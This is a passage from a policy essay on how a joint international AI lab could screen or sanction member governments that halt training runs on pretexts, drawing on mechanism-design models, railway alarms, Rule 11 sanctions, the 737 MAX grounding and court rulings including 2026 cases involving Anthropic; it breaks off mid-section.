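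The same rule applies to members that want to continue. If a run continues only because C claims to have strong evidence that it is safe, the lab should check C's claim. Screening only the member calling the halt would leave that claim unchecked.

Giving plain votes a baseline weight reduces the number of checks. Agents with weak evidence have the most to gain from exaggerating, and if their plain votes counted for almost nothing, the decision-maker would have to check strong claims more often to deter them. This is an argument for a joint lab to give some weight to a halt request made without evidence, which would help a government whose warning came from a secret source.

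### How well does the model fit a halt?

In the main version of the model, a check always reveals the truth. Erlanson and Kleiner also consider checks that expose a lie with probability *p* and otherwise appear to confirm it. If a scheme keeps agents honest with these weaker checks, the agent with the strongest evidence is at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely to get its way as the agent with the weakest. If the ratio were larger, the agent with the weakest evidence would gain by lying even if the decision-maker checked every claim.

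This limit is severe when checks are poor. If checks expose half of all lies, a lab that wanted to honour 90 per cent of the best-supported halts would also have to honour at least 45 per cent of plain requests. If they expose nine lies in ten, it would still have to honour 9 per cent. The limit often has no effect when the two outcomes start out equally likely, because plain votes then succeed often enough anyway. It matters more for a lab that normally expects to continue training. The limit exists partly because the only penalty for lying in the model is losing the decision. A lab that could penalise liars further could trust strong claims more often.

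When checks are imperfect, the decision-maker must sometimes also check claims that are not decisive, or exaggerating would carry no risk. Even these imperfect checks never reject a true claim, so the model leaves out one of the main ways a screener could block a needed halt.

Another assumption is that an agent's support for the policy suggests the policy is good. A member that wants to hold its partners back may be most eager to halt when the run is going well, so its request to halt could be a reason to continue. Erlanson and Kleiner note that when interests conflict this strongly, the decision-maker may have to check plain votes too or adjust the weights.

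In the model, each agent's information is also independent of the others', and agents care only about their own. Members of a joint lab would share much of their evidence, and a dangerous run would threaten them all. This could make screening easier. A member that cares about what its partners know has less reason to exaggerate, because it could end up stopping a run that their evidence shows to be safe. The lab can check less often if members care enough about their partners' evidence, though it cannot stop checking entirely. It can reduce checks little, if at all, when a member gives that evidence little weight, as one that mainly wants a delay would.

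The scheme also needs a decision-maker separate from the agents that will keep funding checks even though they never catch anyone. A joint lab's members would own the decision-maker, and after several honest halts they might well cut its budget. Finally, the model leaves out the time a check takes. If a dangerous run continues during the check, checking does the most harm when the warning is true, and the lab can avoid that harm only by stopping the chips first. Working out which claims could change the decision is still a sensible way to start a review, but the model does not show that the lab should review a halt before it takes effect.

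### The railway passenger alarm

Railways have long dealt with passengers who want to stop a shared train. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, required trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping to have a way for passengers to communicate with the crew. Passengers who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause" faced a penalty. Later alarms applied the brake. Perez describes a 1933 handle labelled with instructions to pull it to stop the train and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use.

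Even then, crews sometimes overrode the alarm. In Hansard (1909), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Winston Churchill said that during a violent attack in a railway carriage, the driver noticed that someone had pulled the chain but ran on to the next station, less than a mile away. Hansard (1932) records a pretext that failed. Staff on a train to Hull ignored the cord when a passenger pulled it, after he had told them he would do so to make the train stop at a station where it was not due to call. Members of a joint lab are unlikely to reveal such a plan in advance.

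Estimates of misuse vary widely. An old newspaper item in Papers Past, an online archive, reported that about 200 passengers a year stopped British trains, the great majority in genuine distress. Holden (2019), in *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*, reported 219 malicious alarms in 2018 on the trains of a single operator in eastern England. They caused more than 4,000 minutes of delay, a little under 20 minutes each. Some came from passengers who had slept past their stop. The alarm applied the emergency brakes at once and the driver could not override it, so nobody screened these alarms beforehand, and the abuse occurred despite fines of up to £1,000.

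The East Anglian Daily Times reported 89 more alarms on the same operator's trains between April and early September 2021. Most were classed as malicious, and 13 per cent came from people who wanted help. That share is close to the base case, in which one halt in ten is needed, but people who want help do not always need the train to stop.

Many modern passenger alarms let the driver decide whether to stop the train. European Union (2025) rules require the alarm to apply the brakes directly when a train is at a platform or leaving one. Elsewhere, the train brakes automatically unless the driver acknowledges the alarm within about ten seconds. Passengers must also be able to tell that the driver has acknowledged it. According to BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail*, the system should let the driver keep the train moving or stop it somewhere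 safe. A joint lab could use a similar rule with a longer deadline, stopping the training run unless a screener responded in time.

Stopping a train suddenly between stations can itself be dangerous. If a passenger uses the alarm in a London Underground tunnel, the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with most emergencies better. Preventing hoaxes is not part of that reasoning, and Perez finds that regulators have penalized misuse since the first alarms. A lab can stop a training run safely at almost any point, so the railways' main reason for letting someone other than the person raising the alarm decide does not apply.

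### What went wrong at Holland Park

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) shows how a review can fail even after the machine has stopped. In August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a train as it left the station. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres because most of it was still beside the platform. The doors stayed locked. When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, he misheard passengers' shouts of "fire" as "fight". Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell to the control room, but nobody had told him.

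The driver then left his cab to investigate. Passengers pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes, and most of them heard nothing in reply. About 13 people, including children, climbed out between the carriages before he opened the doors, just under four minutes after the train had stopped. The train was not on fire, and investigators received no reports of injuries. The driver had handled five alarms in the previous four years, but each had involved a single handle. Ten years later, a larger group of around 100 passengers also got themselves out of a train, this one smoky, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024).

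A joint lab could make the same mistakes if a member's warning went to one office and the supporting evidence to another. A government that heard nothing back might also act alone, for instance by cutting the power to a data centre on its territory. The lab could easily reduce that risk by confirming at once that it had received the warning and saying when it would decide.

In other ways, a train driver has a much easier job than a lab's screener. The driver is on the same train as the passengers and gains almost nothing by ignoring a fire, while a member's partners may gain a great deal by continuing a run. The driver can walk back and look for smoke, but experts might study a model for weeks and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. A moving train soon reaches a station where help is available, whereas continuing a training run produces a more capable model, which makes matters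 worse if the warning was right. The incentive for abuse is also larger with training halts. A passenger who has missed a stop may save half an hour by pulling the handle, but a government could gain months for its own industry, and a £1,000 fine would not deter it.

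## Can later punishment deter false halts without deterring real ones?

When misusing a train's alarm is punished with a fine, a passenger can stop the train first and face any penalty later. Much of accident law works the same way. People act as they see fit and pay if they wrongly cause harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares this system, called liability, with safety regulation, which constrains people before anyone gets hurt. The choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

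In a joint lab, the harm would be a member state halting training on a pretext. Each member knows its own motives better than any screener could, which favours later sanctions. A government that knows its safety concern is invented can weigh the gain from a halt against the likely penalty, without anyone else having to discover the truth in advance. The lab's staff will usually know more about the model, though a member may hold intelligence that it cannot share.

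A state could easily cover the cost of chips left idle by a two-week halt (about $24 million in the earlier example), but it could not pay for a lost lead, and a sovereign government can refuse to pay at all. The lab's other members might not try to punish it anyway. The victim of a car crash has good reason to sue the driver, but these members may want to keep the offender's money and data centres, and some may be planning false halts of their own. Bad faith is also hard to prove. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that such gaps weaken the incentives liability creates, and that combining liability with regulation is generally best.

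Sanctions cost less to administer than screening because the lab has to investigate only suspicious halts, while screeners must be available to review every halt. But with perhaps a few halts a year, the saving would be trivial compared with the cost of a training run.

A member who calls a false halt might be unable to pay the penalty or might never be pursued for it, and both are reasons not to rely on penalties alone. How strong these reasons are depends on what the lab could take from a member.

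### What could a lab take away?

The mildest sanction is a bill for the wasted computing time. To ensure it could collect, the lab could require every member to pay a deposit on joining, much like a plaintiff's bond. But a government could then treat the bill as the price of a false halt, and one that expected to gain six months for its own industry would probably regard $24 million as cheap.

Members can suspend another member's votes without its cooperation if they have enough votes to do so. Under Forethought's plan, the US could use its majority to defeat any sanction against itself, unless the rules barred the accused member from voting. The other eight founders would hold an average of 6 per cent of the votes each, so most of them would have little voting power to lose.

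The lab could also withdraw the member's right to halt training. It could enforce this by ignoring the member's orders, unless the chips were on that member's soil. Losing one member's halts might reduce safety only slightly. In the earlier example of ten members watching independently, removing one lowers the chance that anybody notices a dangerous run from 89 to 87 per cent. The reduction would be larger if the member had unusually good evaluators. But losing the right would do little to deter a government that planned to use it only once, just before a breakthrough.

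Expulsion is the heaviest penalty and the hardest to threaten credibly. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) mentions a vendor that made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. The US Agency for International Development reported that the vendor had been barred from further work. An aid programme can buy food elsewhere, but a joint lab could not easily replace a member that supplied a large share of its chips or electricity, so it could most easily expel the members it needed least. An expelled state might also start a rival project with what it had learned.

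Delaying a member's access to the finished model might work better. The lab would control the model, so it could impose the delay without the offender's consent. The delay would also cancel some of the advantage that the member hoped to gain for its industry, but it would not deter a member that wanted the project to fail.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a member gains G from a pretextual halt. An inquiry exposes the pretext with probability q, and the penalty is then F. The member expects to gain G − qF overall, so the penalty deters it only if

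qF > G

A member with a genuine warning also faces some risk. Let v be its own benefit from stopping the run, and r the chance that the inquiry wrongly finds bad faith. The member will keep quiet if

rF > v

Lawyers say punishment has a chilling effect when fear of it deters legitimate conduct. To deter abuse without this effect, the penalty must be greater than G/q and less than v/r.

A penalty that deters false halts without deterring genuine ones may not exist. Suppose a member government gains 10 from a false halt and has a 5 per cent chance of being punished for it. The fine must then exceed 200 to deter the false halt. If a genuine halt has a 1 per cent chance of being punished by mistake, a member with a real warning expects to lose more than 2 by acting on it. Suppose also that stopping the run is worth 15 to the lab, shared equally among ten members. The member would gain only 1.5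 from halting, so it stays silent and the lab loses the 15. No fine works in this example, because deterring the false halt takes a fine above 200, and any fine above 150 also deters the genuine one.

| Illustrative case | q | r | Member's benefit (v) | Fine needed to deter abuse | Fine that silences a genuine halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 5% | 1% | 1.5 | Above 200 | Above 150 |
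| Better detection | 8% | 1% | 1.5 | Above 125 | Above 150 |
| Fewer wrongful findings | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5 | Above 200 | Above 300 |
| Seven members | 5% | 1% | 2.14 | Above 200 | Above 214 |
| Lower standard of proof | 10% | 3% | 1.5 | Above 100 | Above 50 |

A workable fine exists in the second, third and fourth cases. Whether one exists depends on how well the inquiry distinguishes pretextual halts from genuine ones. When there are ten members, the inquiry must be at least 6.7 times as likely to condemn a pretextual halt as a genuine one. Accepting weaker proof exposes more pretexts, but in the last row it lowers this ratio because wrongful findings rise faster. Adding members raises the ratio required, because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit from a needed halt while the one that orders it still bears all the risk of punishment.

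The benefit of 15 could represent a 1 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 1,500. If the evidence pointed to a 2 per cent chance, the member's share would be 3, and it would halt the run despite the fine. A government convinced that disaster was near would hardly consider the fine. The halts that a lab loses to the fine will mostly be those based on weak evidence, as early warnings tend to be.

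The arithmetic also assumes that both kinds of member expect to pay the full fine. An honest member that respects the lab's rulings would expect to, but a cynical member might expect to bargain half of it away. The lab would then have to set the fine above 400 to deter the cynical member, and the honest member would expect to lose 4.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that such errors do the most damage when the person at risk of punishment gets only part of the benefit. In their example, a company is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. After an accident, a court can tell which precautions the company took, but may wrongly conclude that a safe design needed more. Some companies with safe designs therefore never build, even though the public would have gained. A regulator can encourage them to build by classifying designs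 in advance and limiting companies' liability for those it considers safe, even if the regulator also makes mistakes.

A member that orders a genuine halt is much like the company with the safe design, because nine-tenths of the benefit goes to its partners. A lab could protect members from punishment if their evidence met an agreed standard. By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning, the lab should protect them completely if even the halts that qualified by mistake were worth having on balance. Otherwise, it should only reduce the penalty.

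They assume that nobody can subsidise the company, but a lab could reward members for halts that proved justified. In the ten-member example, an expected reward of slightly more than half a unit would persuade the honest member to act. The lab would have to decide carefully what counted as justified, because a member with a pretext might sometimes collect the reward too.

### When the lab can only take back the gain

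Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study the effect of limited penalties. In their model, someone awards a single prize, such as a grant or a job, to one of several applicants. Each applicant privately knows how much good would come of choosing them. The awarder has to rely on what they say, but learns the truth about the winner afterwards and can destroy a fraction *c* of the winner's gain. This fraction is always less than one, because the winner enjoys the prize for a while or because recovery sometimes fails.

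If the prize goes to whoever makes the highest claim, a weak applicant who tells the truth has almost no chance of winning, so they do better by exaggerating, even if the winner later loses part of the prize. Better applicants then have to exaggerate too, until everyone makes the maximum claim and the award is effectively random.

Weak applicants will stay honest only if they have a real chance of winning that way. If the strongest applicants win with probability *g* and the penalty destroys a share *c* of a liar's gain, a weak applicant who lies can expect (1 − *c*)*g* of the prize, so honest weak applicants must win at least that often. For example, if the penalty destroys 40 per cent of the gain and the strongest applicants win half the time, the weakest must win at least 30 per cent of the time. Erlanson and Kleiner found a limit of the same form for imperfect checks made before a decision.

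With many applicants, the best method is to shortlist everyone who reports being above a single bar, along with some who report being below it, and pick the winner at random from that list. With few applicants, the highest claim wins, but all claims must fall between a floor and a ceiling, which limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating.

A member that requests a training halt on a pretext gains delay. Suppose an inquiry always exposes the pretext two months into a planned six-month halt, and the lab restarts the run at once. The member then loses two-thirds of the delay it wanted. If that loss were the only deterrent, the lab would have to honour the weakest requests at least a third as often as the strongest to keep members honest. If the inquiry exposed only 5 per cent of pretexts, the lab would have to honour the weakest requests at least 95 per cent as often as the strongest, even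 if each exposure cancelled the entire gain. The lab could then hardly treat weak and strong requests differently.

Taking back the gain is therefore not enough to deter a false halt unless exposure is certain. A member that might escape exposure still profits on average, so the lab has to threaten a further penalty, such as loss of the member's votes or deposit. The lab could also reduce the temptation to lie by letting each member occasionally call a short halt without giving reasons. This would be like letting some weak applicants onto the shortlist.

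The model is less useful for judging whether punishment would deter real halts, because its penalty never falls on an honest winner. Members also do not usually compete for a halt the way applicants compete for a job. A system that has punished people wrongly would provide better evidence on the effects of wrongful punishment.

### Sanctions for baseless lawsuits

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges sanction lawyers and parties for baseless court filings. The version in force from 1983 required a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a document. By signing, the lawyer certified that the document had a basis in fact and in either existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it, and that it was not being filed for an improper purpose, such as unnecessary delay. Filing for an improper purpose is quite close to the charge against a pretextual halt.

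The older version of Rule 11, reproduced in Hess (1992), *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, allowed discipline for a "wilful violation". Under the 1983 version, judges considered what the lawyer should have known and had to impose a sanction if they found a violation. Kritzer and Zemans (1993), in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, report that sanctions appear in three published cases from 1938 to 1976 and in 379 from 1983 to 1989. The difference is very large, though published cases are a poor guide to everything courts do.

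A lab could make a similar change by penalising members that failed to examine the available evidence, without having to prove why they wanted the halt. It would then be easier to penalise abusers, and also honest governments that acted hastily.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) is the most reassuring study of whether the rule discouraged sound claims. The center, a research agency of the federal courts, searched 55,328 cases in five districts and found Rule 11 activity in 980. It estimated that Rule 11 would come up in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. Judges imposed sanctions in 20 to 31 per cent of their Rule 11 rulings, depending on the district. The median payment to the other side ranged from $1,000 to $3,776, and the largest was $50,000.

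Critics worried most about civil-rights plaintiffs, whose lawyers often ask courts to extend the law. Rule 11 activity was more common in these cases than in many others; in Arizona, the center expected it in 6.9 per cent of civil-rights cases and 3.4 per cent of contract cases. But judges were not especially harsh on civil-rights plaintiffs who had lawyers. They imposed sanctions in 7 to 26 per cent of rulings against those plaintiffs or their lawyers, compared with 22 to 33 per cent for everyone else.

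Thomas Willging, one of the center's researchers, then read the file of every civil-rights case that had ended in sanctions in the five districts. He found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. In one Arizona case, a judge ordered a plaintiff and his lawyer to pay $6,000, but later withdrew the award against the lawyer to avoid discouraging others. The center also surveyed federal trial judges, and only 5 per cent of the 503 who answered the question thought the rule had impeded the law's development.

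Researchers can learn little from judges or case files about lawsuits that nobody filed. A low sanction rate might mean that judges treated civil-rights lawyers fairly, or that those lawyers had already dropped their riskier claims.

Kritzer, Zemans and colleagues sent questionnaires to 4,496 federal litigators in 11 districts in 1991, and 3,358 replied. Of the 2,421 whose answers they analysed for local differences, 18.3 per cent had turned down a case or advised a client to drop or settle one in the previous year, primarily because of Rule 11. Only 7.7 per cent had worked on a case in which a judge imposed sanctions. Lawyers who worked alone or in very small firms were especially likely to have turned cases away, as were lawyers for civil-rights plaintiffs, even compared with other plaintiffs' lawyers.

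The 18.3 per cent is a share of lawyers, not of lawsuits. It mixes deterrence with chilling because the question covered both lawsuits that the lawyer thought had some merit and weak cases that the rule was supposed to discourage. The civil-rights result is still what we would expect from the chilling condition if these lawyers earned little from cases that helped many people besides their clients. A small state in a joint lab could face the same problem, because it would get a modest share of the benefit and have fewer resources to defend itself before an inquiry.

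Judges also made mistakes. Among the published appeals that the Federal Judicial Center reviewed, higher courts overturned 69 orders imposing sanctions. The center notes that in 19 per cent of those reversals, or about 13, the appeal court found that the supposedly groundless claim or defence was sound. The use of sanctions also varied by judge. One judge in Arizona imposed them in none of the rulings in the sample, and another did so in 57 per cent.

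Lawyers could misuse the procedure for punishing abuse. In the center's survey, 95 per cent of judges said that at least some requests for sanctions were groundless. According to its *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, 38 per cent thought half or more were. Half of the judges said that a request usually made opposing lawyers more quarrelsome. Members of a joint lab could likewise use accusations of bad faith to discredit a partner whose warning was inconvenient.

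Most judges thought the rule had a slight or moderate deterrent effect on groundless complaints. Only 23 per cent rated sanctions "very effective" for managing groundless litigation, while 51 per cent said the same of prompt rulings on motions to dismiss. A lab might similarly discourage false halts more by ending them quickly than by punishing them months later.

The committee responsible for Rule 11 concluded that the criticisms were often exaggerated but had some merit. Tobias (1992), in *Civil Rights Plaintiffs and the Proposed Revision of Rule 11*, considered a revised draft much better than the 1983 rule, but thought it might still give civil rights plaintiffs too little protection. The softer 1993 version made sanctions discretionary and limited their purpose to deterrence. It also gave lawyers a "safe harbor" of 21 days to correct a filing after the other side gave notice of a possible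 violation (*Supreme Court Review*, 1993).

The dispute continued after the change, as the title of Hart (2002), *Still Chilling After All These Years*, suggests. When Congress considered a tougher rule in 2011, the New York County Lawyers' Association (NYCLA) objected in its *Comments on the Proposed Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011, H.R. 966* that the rule would hit civil-rights lawyers hardest.

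A joint lab could copy the safe harbor by letting a member lift a challenged halt without penalty, but the deadline would have to be much shorter than 21 days. If a rival needed a year to catch up, a 21-day halt would use up nearly 6 per cent of the lab's lead, and the member could do the same on the next run, again without penalty.

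## Why is bad faith hard to prove after a halt?

Investigators looking into a suspicious halt could ask whether the run was dangerous, whether stopping it was reasonable given what the member knew at the time, and whether the member believed the reason it gave. Bad faith depends on the third question, for which they will usually have the least evidence. They will be tempted to answer one of the easier questions instead and treat the answer as a verdict on motive.

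A halt may be genuine even if the run was harmless, or a pretext even if the run was dangerous. In either case, the government could have a lot of evidence or almost none.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China's aviation regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the plane the next day, noting that both aircraft were new and had come down soon after take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, said on 12 March that its review gave no basis for grounding it. European regulators stopped flights the same day. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, the last major authority to do so, after satellite tracking and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. Investigators later traced both to flight-control software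 that pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. The FAA kept the plane grounded until November 2020.

China's order to ground the plane was right because the plane was dangerous. It was debatable whether the order was also reasonable on 11 March. Two similar crashes in five months are a lot for a new aircraft, but nobody yet knew the cause, and the FAA drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. The Chinese regulator's motive doesn't affect whether the order was right or reasonable. A regulator that grounded the plane that week purely to embarrass Boeing would have protected its passengers just as well.

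A joint lab might still want to punish a member that halted training on a pretext, even if the halt turned out to be right, because a member that lies about its reasons will probably stop a safe run eventually. But it would be punishing a halt that had helped the lab, and other members might conclude that they could be punished even for halts that were right.

The crash investigators also had wreckage and flight recorders from two accidents. A lab's inquiry into a successful halt would have no such evidence, because the halt prevents the accident that would have justified it.

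### What an inquiry cannot see

Engineers can test the last checkpoint of a halted run, but they learn only what the model was like when training stopped. The member may have feared what the model would become three weeks later. The lab could find out by continuing the run, but the halt was meant to prevent that. If the lab changes the training method before resuming, a safe result is weak evidence that the original plan was safe.

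The government suspected of bad faith holds most of the evidence of its motive, which might include cabinet minutes, intelligence reports, and messages between the industry ministry and the government's AI safety institute. Unless the founding treaty required members to hand over such papers, investigators could only ask for them. An honest government might refuse in order to protect a source. Governments also act against AI systems without disclosing their grounds. Perez notes that the US disclosed no specific national-security finding when it ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

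A government also consists of many people. Its safety institute may report a worrying test result to a trade minister who welcomes it, and both may brief the prime minister who signs the order. There may then be no single answer to what "the member" believed.

Finally, international tribunals generally presume that states act in good faith, so the accuser has to prove otherwise. This protects honest states from hostile partners, but it also means that a member acting on a pretext wins whenever the evidence is unclear. Kakhidze (2018), in *Enforcement of the ECtHR Grand Chamber Judgment Merabishvili v. Georgia*, counted only seven cases in almost sixty years in which the European Court of Human Rights had found that a government deprived someone of liberty for an improper purpose.

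### How much does "no danger found" prove?

Suppose an inquiry looks at 200 halts, 100 pretextual and 100 genuine. It finds no danger after 95 of the pretextual halts; the other five happened to stop a dangerous run. It also finds no danger after 70 of the genuine halts, because some were honest false alarms and some stopped a danger that left no trace in the checkpoint. Of the 165 halts with a finding of "no danger", 95 were pretextual, so that finding raises the probability of a pretext from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent.

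By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds of a pretext by the ratio of the finding's probability after a pretextual halt to its probability after a genuine one. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, whatever the prior odds, so the finding is very weak evidence of a pretext.

If a tribunal punished members whenever bad faith was more likely than not, a 58 per cent probability would be enough to convict, and members would be punished for 70 of the 100 genuine halts. That is far too unreliable a basis for penalties, because the ten-member lab discussed earlier needed an inquiry at least 6.7 times as likely to condemn a pretextual halt as a genuine one.

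Documents can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the inquiry can also search the member's papers, and it finds an incriminating message, such as a minister welcoming the chance to catch up, after 20 per cent of pretextual halts and 1 per cent of genuine ones. Suppose too that these rates are the same whether or not the run was dangerous.

| What the inquiry finds | Pretext 10% likely at the start | 50% likely at the start | 90% likely at the start |
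|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 13% | 58% | 92% |
| No danger and no incriminating message | 11% | 52% | 91% |
| No danger and an incriminating message | 75% | 96% | over 99% |
| Danger | 2% | 14% | 60% |

An incriminating message would almost prove bad faith to anyone who began with an open mind, but no such message turns up in four out of five pretextual halts. In those cases, investigators know little more after the search than they did before it. Members that already distrusted the accused would still distrust it, and its friends would feel vindicated.

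Evidence of bad faith builds slowly, even when a member halts training repeatedly. If a member's halts are either all pretextual or all genuine, and the inquiry's findings are independent, it would take ten findings of "no danger" in a row to raise the probability of bad faith from 50 per cent to above 95 per cent. By then a lab would have lost a great deal of training time. The member's partners might reasonably suspect bad faith sooner, but they could hardly call it proven.

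### What tribunals have required

Courts and trade panels have had to judge governments' motives despite these obstacles, though none of their cases involved a joint lab. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) is the most useful on mixed motives. Georgia had detained Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, during a criminal investigation of him. He argued that the government really wanted to remove him from politics. He also said officials had secretly taken him from his cell one night and pressed him for information about other matters.

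Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to restrict rights for purposes the convention does not allow. When a state has both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, the European Court of Human Rights decides which was predominant by looking at all the circumstances as they develop (Strasbourg Observers, 2017). The court also considers how reprehensible the forbidden purpose is, according to LawEuro's *Other Convention provisions / Overview of the Case-law of the ECHR 2017*.

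Merabishvili failed to show that Georgia had detained him mainly to end his political career. But 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili* reported that the court found his account of the night-time questioning convincing enough to treat as proven. The court concluded that the predominant purpose of the detention had changed. Georgia was at first investigating offences on reasonable suspicion, but later, according to the passage quoted by Agenda.ge, it mainly wanted information about the death of another former prime minister and the bank accounts of a former president.

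The decisive evidence was that a suspect had been secretly taken from his cell at night, which the official purpose of an ordinary criminal investigation could not explain. The court applied no special standard of proof. Under its usual approach, it can draw inferences against a government that withholds relevant evidence only it has, without a satisfactory explanation. A joint lab could adopt the same rule, but it would have to decide whether protecting an intelligence source counted as a satisfactory explanation. If it did, members using a pretext would claim to be protecting a source.

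A member's purpose can also change during a training halt. It might stop a run out of real fear, learn within a week that the fear was baseless, and then refuse to lift the halt until it gets a data centre. An inquiry that looked only at the original order would clear the member. The refusal would be easier to judge, because by then the lab would have test results to compare with the member's reasons.

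World Trade Organization (WTO) panels have asked much less of governments. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia relied on a clause that lets WTO members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had amounted to one since 2014. It then asked only whether the restrictions were "not implausible" as protection for Russia's security, and found that they met this standard. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) called the standard "relatively lax".

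Publicly known facts about the conflict were enough to decide the case, and Russia did not have to prove its motives. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, analysed the economics of the restrictions and found "obvious economic motivations", which they argue cast doubt on Russia's good faith in applying them. A member of a joint lab could likewise pass the test with a plausible safety concern while mainly wanting to help its own industry.

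Panels can still use the test to reject excuses that have nothing to do with the measure. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar and failed to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels. The panel found no plausible link between that failure and Saudi security. A joint lab could use the same reasoning to condemn a member that stopped a training run over an ability the model could not possibly acquire. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also leave open whether a panel would, or should, demand more in a dispute further removed from armed conflict, as most disputes between a lab's members presumably would be.

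The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows what strong evidence of a pretext looks like. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The court concluded, by five votes to four, that this reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department, and the census went ahead without the question.

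The challengers had obtained internal documents through discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit can compel each other to hand over evidence. Faegre Drinker (2019), another law firm, quotes the court's account of what the documents showed. The secretary had been determined to add the question since taking office and told his staff to make it happen. Officials looked for another agency that would request the data, and the secretary eventually approached the attorney general himself. The voting-rights reason came late in the process.

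The court contrasted this with the typical case, in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. Here the department gave only the voting-rights reason, which did not match the documents. An agency that had also wanted the data for voting-rights enforcement from the start might have won despite the same evidence. The penalty was also mild, because the department could try again with a better explanation.

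### Two American rulings about one AI company

In 2026 two American courts considered whether the US government had used national security as a pretext for acting against the AI company Anthropic. The government had restricted purchases from Anthropic, not halted its training, but the judges faced much the same problem of proof. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

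*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government's security reasons "appear pretextual" and that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the timing. The memo containing the government's whole rationale was dated one business day after Hegseth's order, and nobody had documented a supply chain concern during the two sides' years of working together. An 18-month vetting process had ended in a Top Secret clearance.

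The government's reasons also changed. On 17 March the official who had written the memo warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude around a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates to the model. His conduct did not fit the stated fear either. The day after the department formally designated the company a security risk, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

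The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that officials would not have kept negotiating if the company's speech had been the real problem. Lin read the continuing talks as a sign that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then make a deal. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the law required the government to prove that it *would* have acted anyway, not just that it *could* have.

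On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under both that statute and the Constitution. According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech. The two courts applied different laws, and the appeals court stressed the deference it owed to the executive on national security. Even so, within a month, judges reached strikingly different conclusions about the same officials and dispute.

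The appeals court also removed one question of motive from the case. Anthropic had argued that the statute covered only suppliers with ill intent, but the majority looked at what the company did, regardless of its reasons, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree.

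Lin had unusually good evidence, partly because the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions in angry social media posts. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises both the flimsy security claims and the posts. A government planning a pretextual halt would be foolish to show its anger publicly, and would write the safety memo before ordering the halt.

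Still, a joint lab could look for several of Lin's clues without access to a member's archives. The lab could require a member to file its reasons and evidence when it ordered a halt, which would expose later changes of story. It could also record whether the member acted as if it believed the run was dangerous. A government that called a run an extreme danger while planning a similar run at home, or offered to lift the halt in return for more equity, would have to explain the inconsistency.

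### Which motive counts?

The "would have acted anyway" test and the European court's predominant-purpose test can give different answers. Suppose a government orders a halt whenever its reasons add up to at least 10 on some scale.

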